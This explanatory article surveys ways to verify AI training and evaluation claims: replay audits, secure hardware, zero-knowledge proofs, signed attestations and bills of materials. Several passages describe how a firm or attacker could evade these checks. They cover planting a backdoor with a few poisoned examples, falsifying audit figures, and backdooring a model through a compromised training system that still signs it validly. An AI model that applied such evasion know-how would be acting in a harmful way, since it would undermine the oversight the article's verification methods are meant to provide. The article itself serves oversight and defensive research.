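The audit of the larger model took about two and a half minutes, compared with six minutes for the training. Making the training exactly repeatable slowed it by 13 to 50 percent, with the biggest delays for long texts. This let the researchers reproduce all 2,100 steps they replayed on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the firm.

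The auditor still sees the checkpoints and examples for the replayed stretches, and the reported figures for every step. The hospital already has its own data, but the firm may not want to show anyone its model. ReplayAudit therefore does more to reduce how much an auditor must recompute than to protect the firm's secrets.

### How many stretches to check

If an auditor replays randomly chosen stretches of a long run, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is:

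Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of stretches falsified)^(number replayed)

If the firm falsified 5 percent of the stretches, each one the auditor picks has a 95 percent chance of being genuine. The chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, so the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of catching the firm.

| Share falsified | 10 replays | 60 replays | 300 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
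| 5% | 40% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

The run's length hardly matters. Sixty replays work about as well for a run of a million stretches as for a run of a thousand. They work slightly better for a very short run because the auditor never picks the same stretch twice.

Sampling is much worse at finding a single false step. If only one of 200 steps is false, the auditor must check 180 to have a 90 percent chance of selecting it. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can plant a backdoor with only a few pieces of training data. Random replay is therefore a good way to catch a firm that skips a lot of work to save money, but it would probably miss a careful saboteur.

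Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on steps whose recorded figures looked unusual. When the planted fault was that some steps adjusted the weights four times too strongly, this cut the time for an audit by 49 percent in one test and 67 percent in another. When the fault was skipped updates, the false steps looked normal, and the audit took 38 percent longer than one that chose steps at random. The researchers also set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't have. And a firm that knew about the method could report ordinary-looking figures for its false steps.

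### Keeping the model secret

Secure hardware can replay training without showing the client the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider trains on ordinary chips and commits to hashes of its intermediate results. The client then chooses blocks of the computation, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. Secure hardware on the provider's premises recomputes those blocks, and the client learns only whether the results match.

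Keeping these records slowed the fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11 to 28 percent. Running the entire training inside secure hardware would be far slower. A small image model took 31 times as long to train that way. But the check allows for small numerical differences between chips, and Xia and colleagues warn that a cheating provider could hide changes within such a margin.

Zero-knowledge proofs need no special hardware. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* uses the example of an auditor and an insurer. The insurer keeps its model private but makes public the statement to be proved, such as "the model we committed to gets 92 percent of these cases right". The insurer's software writes the model's calculation as a long series of simple operations, mostly additions and multiplications, which *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls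 an arithmetic circuit. In a typical system, the insurer commits to the intermediate values and then answers random mathematical questions about them. If the score is false, at least one operation is wrong, and the insurer is extremely unlikely to answer correctly. Extra random numbers disguise the values, so the auditor learns only that the calculation was right.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models in *zkLLMPoT*. The company commits to its model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't train the model on them afterward. In benchmarks of the main operations, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

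A novelist could use this method to learn how well a secret model predicts the text of her book, but a high score would not prove that the developer trained the model on it. The proof covers only the finished model's performance, so customers would need separate evidence that the company serves them the same model.

Proving how a company trained a model is much harder. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for XGBoost, a much simpler method that combines decision trees. Its proof shows that the model came from running the stated procedure on a dataset the company had committed to. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does something similar for a limited form of fine-tuning. Its proof keeps the training examples hidden, but fails if the company skips an update, changes a setting or uses an example that the agreed data policy forbids. In both cases, the dataset could still contain pirated books unless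 the statement being proved includes a rule that excludes them and a reliable way to recognize them.

Each training step adds to the time needed for a proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each step for a small image model. At that rate, a company would need more than two years to prove 80,000 steps one after another.

### Signed claims and bills of materials

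Signed attestations take much less computation than cryptographic proofs because they don't prove that a calculation is correct. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign standard claims about each model. These would cover the data, code, settings and hardware used in training, and whether the released file contains executable code. Each claim would include the model file's hash, so nobody could attach it to a different file. A company downloading the model would run an automatic check that admits the file, blocks it or sets it aside for review. Tan and colleagues have planned tests of this system but not yet reported any.

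Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a prototype called *AIBoMGen* that produces a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a model. Developers upload their data and settings to a platform, which trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the list. The list is more credible than a model card because the platform records what it did, so the developer can't simply invent the entries. Producing the list took about 0.4 seconds per job, even when training lasted nearly four minutes.

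However, developers can use only a few approved training procedures, because anyone who could run their own code on the platform might falsify the record. The team chose this restriction over secure hardware, which it describes as costly and prone to security flaws.

If the platform is trustworthy and nobody has stolen its key, the signature proves that this file came from this recorded process. It doesn't prove that the data were lawful or the model safe. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that their platform would not detect poisoned or biased data in a valid format. But the record could make a later investigation more reliable. If a court orders a developer to hand over its training data, the writers suing it can compare the hash of the files they receive with the one in the bill of materials to check whether the files are the same.

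Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) are more skeptical in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. They describe an attacker who takes over a training system and plants a backdoor in the model. The model would still carry valid signatures, because the signing system would be working as usual. In their view, attestation moves trust from the model to whoever signs for it.

### The distance from frontier training

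Cesarano and Monperrus also argued in April 2026 that outsiders can't check a model by repeating its training, because they would get slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the resulting rounding differences grow over a long training run.

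In September, Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn showed that this problem can be solved, though with a tradeoff. They released Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, after training it on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with software that fixes the order of operations on every supported chip. Anyone can download the data and a checkpoint, replay a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. The run had 80,957 steps, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different ones.

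If volunteers replayed the whole run, they could rule out undisclosed data in this stage of training, which outsiders can't do for other open models. They would still have to search the published data to learn what was in it. The replay also depends on Gensyn's proprietary library, so they should want that independently inspected too.

The repeatable software cost about five times as much to run as ordinary optimized software. Training Open-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 1/2,500 of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and 1/25,000 of the threshold in California's SB 53.

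Replaying a few random steps seems the most promising approach for very large runs, because the number of replays needn't grow with the run. But each step takes a huge amount of computation. If a step takes one minute on 20,000 chips, an auditor with one such chip would need about two weeks to repeat it. Auditors of frontier models would therefore need their own large computers, or would have to use the developer's and check that the developer hadn't interfered.

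Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), mostly at the research organization RAND, studied how governments could verify rules on training runs that use thousands of chips for months. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concludes that security features in the chips, or separate devices attached to them, could eventually do this, but many of these had not yet been built or thoroughly tested. It also suggests staff interviews and whistleblower protections, which need little new technology.

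### Who checks the statement?

A skeptic could object that a mathematical proof moves trust from the company to whoever wrote the statement being proved, and that very few people can read such a statement. If the statement contains an error, a valid proof can support a false conclusion. Suppose a regulator wants proof that an insurer approved at least 40 of 100 claims. The program adds up 100 secret decisions, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and checks that the total is at least 40. If the programmer forgets to require every decision to be 0 or 1, an insurer that rejected every claim could enter 40 for one and 0 for the rest, and its proof would still be valid.

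Such mistakes are common. *SoK* (2024), a study of security flaws in systems that use these proofs, found that most were in this layer, where 95 flaws let false proofs pass and only four blocked true ones. *zkFuzz* (2025) calls writing correct programs of this kind "notoriously difficult", even with modern tools. Replay has the same weakness. An early version of Xia and colleagues' checking program accepted two forged records because it didn't check the steps leading up to the selected ones.

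Most people would have to rely on experts, as the skeptic says, but that is still better than relying on the company, provided the company publishes the statement and the checking program. One capable critic can then find an error and demonstrate it to everyone, as engineers did with the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders can't do this when a claim rests on secret records. The regulator in the example should pay independent programmers to look for errors in the statement before accepting any proofs.

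Better programming can't ensure that the statement being proved is the right one to prove. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors can verify that a model scores below a limit on a risk test, someone must separately establish that the test and the limit address the danger. A developer could prove that its model fails a test of weapons knowledge even though the model could help someone build a weapon that the test didn't cover.
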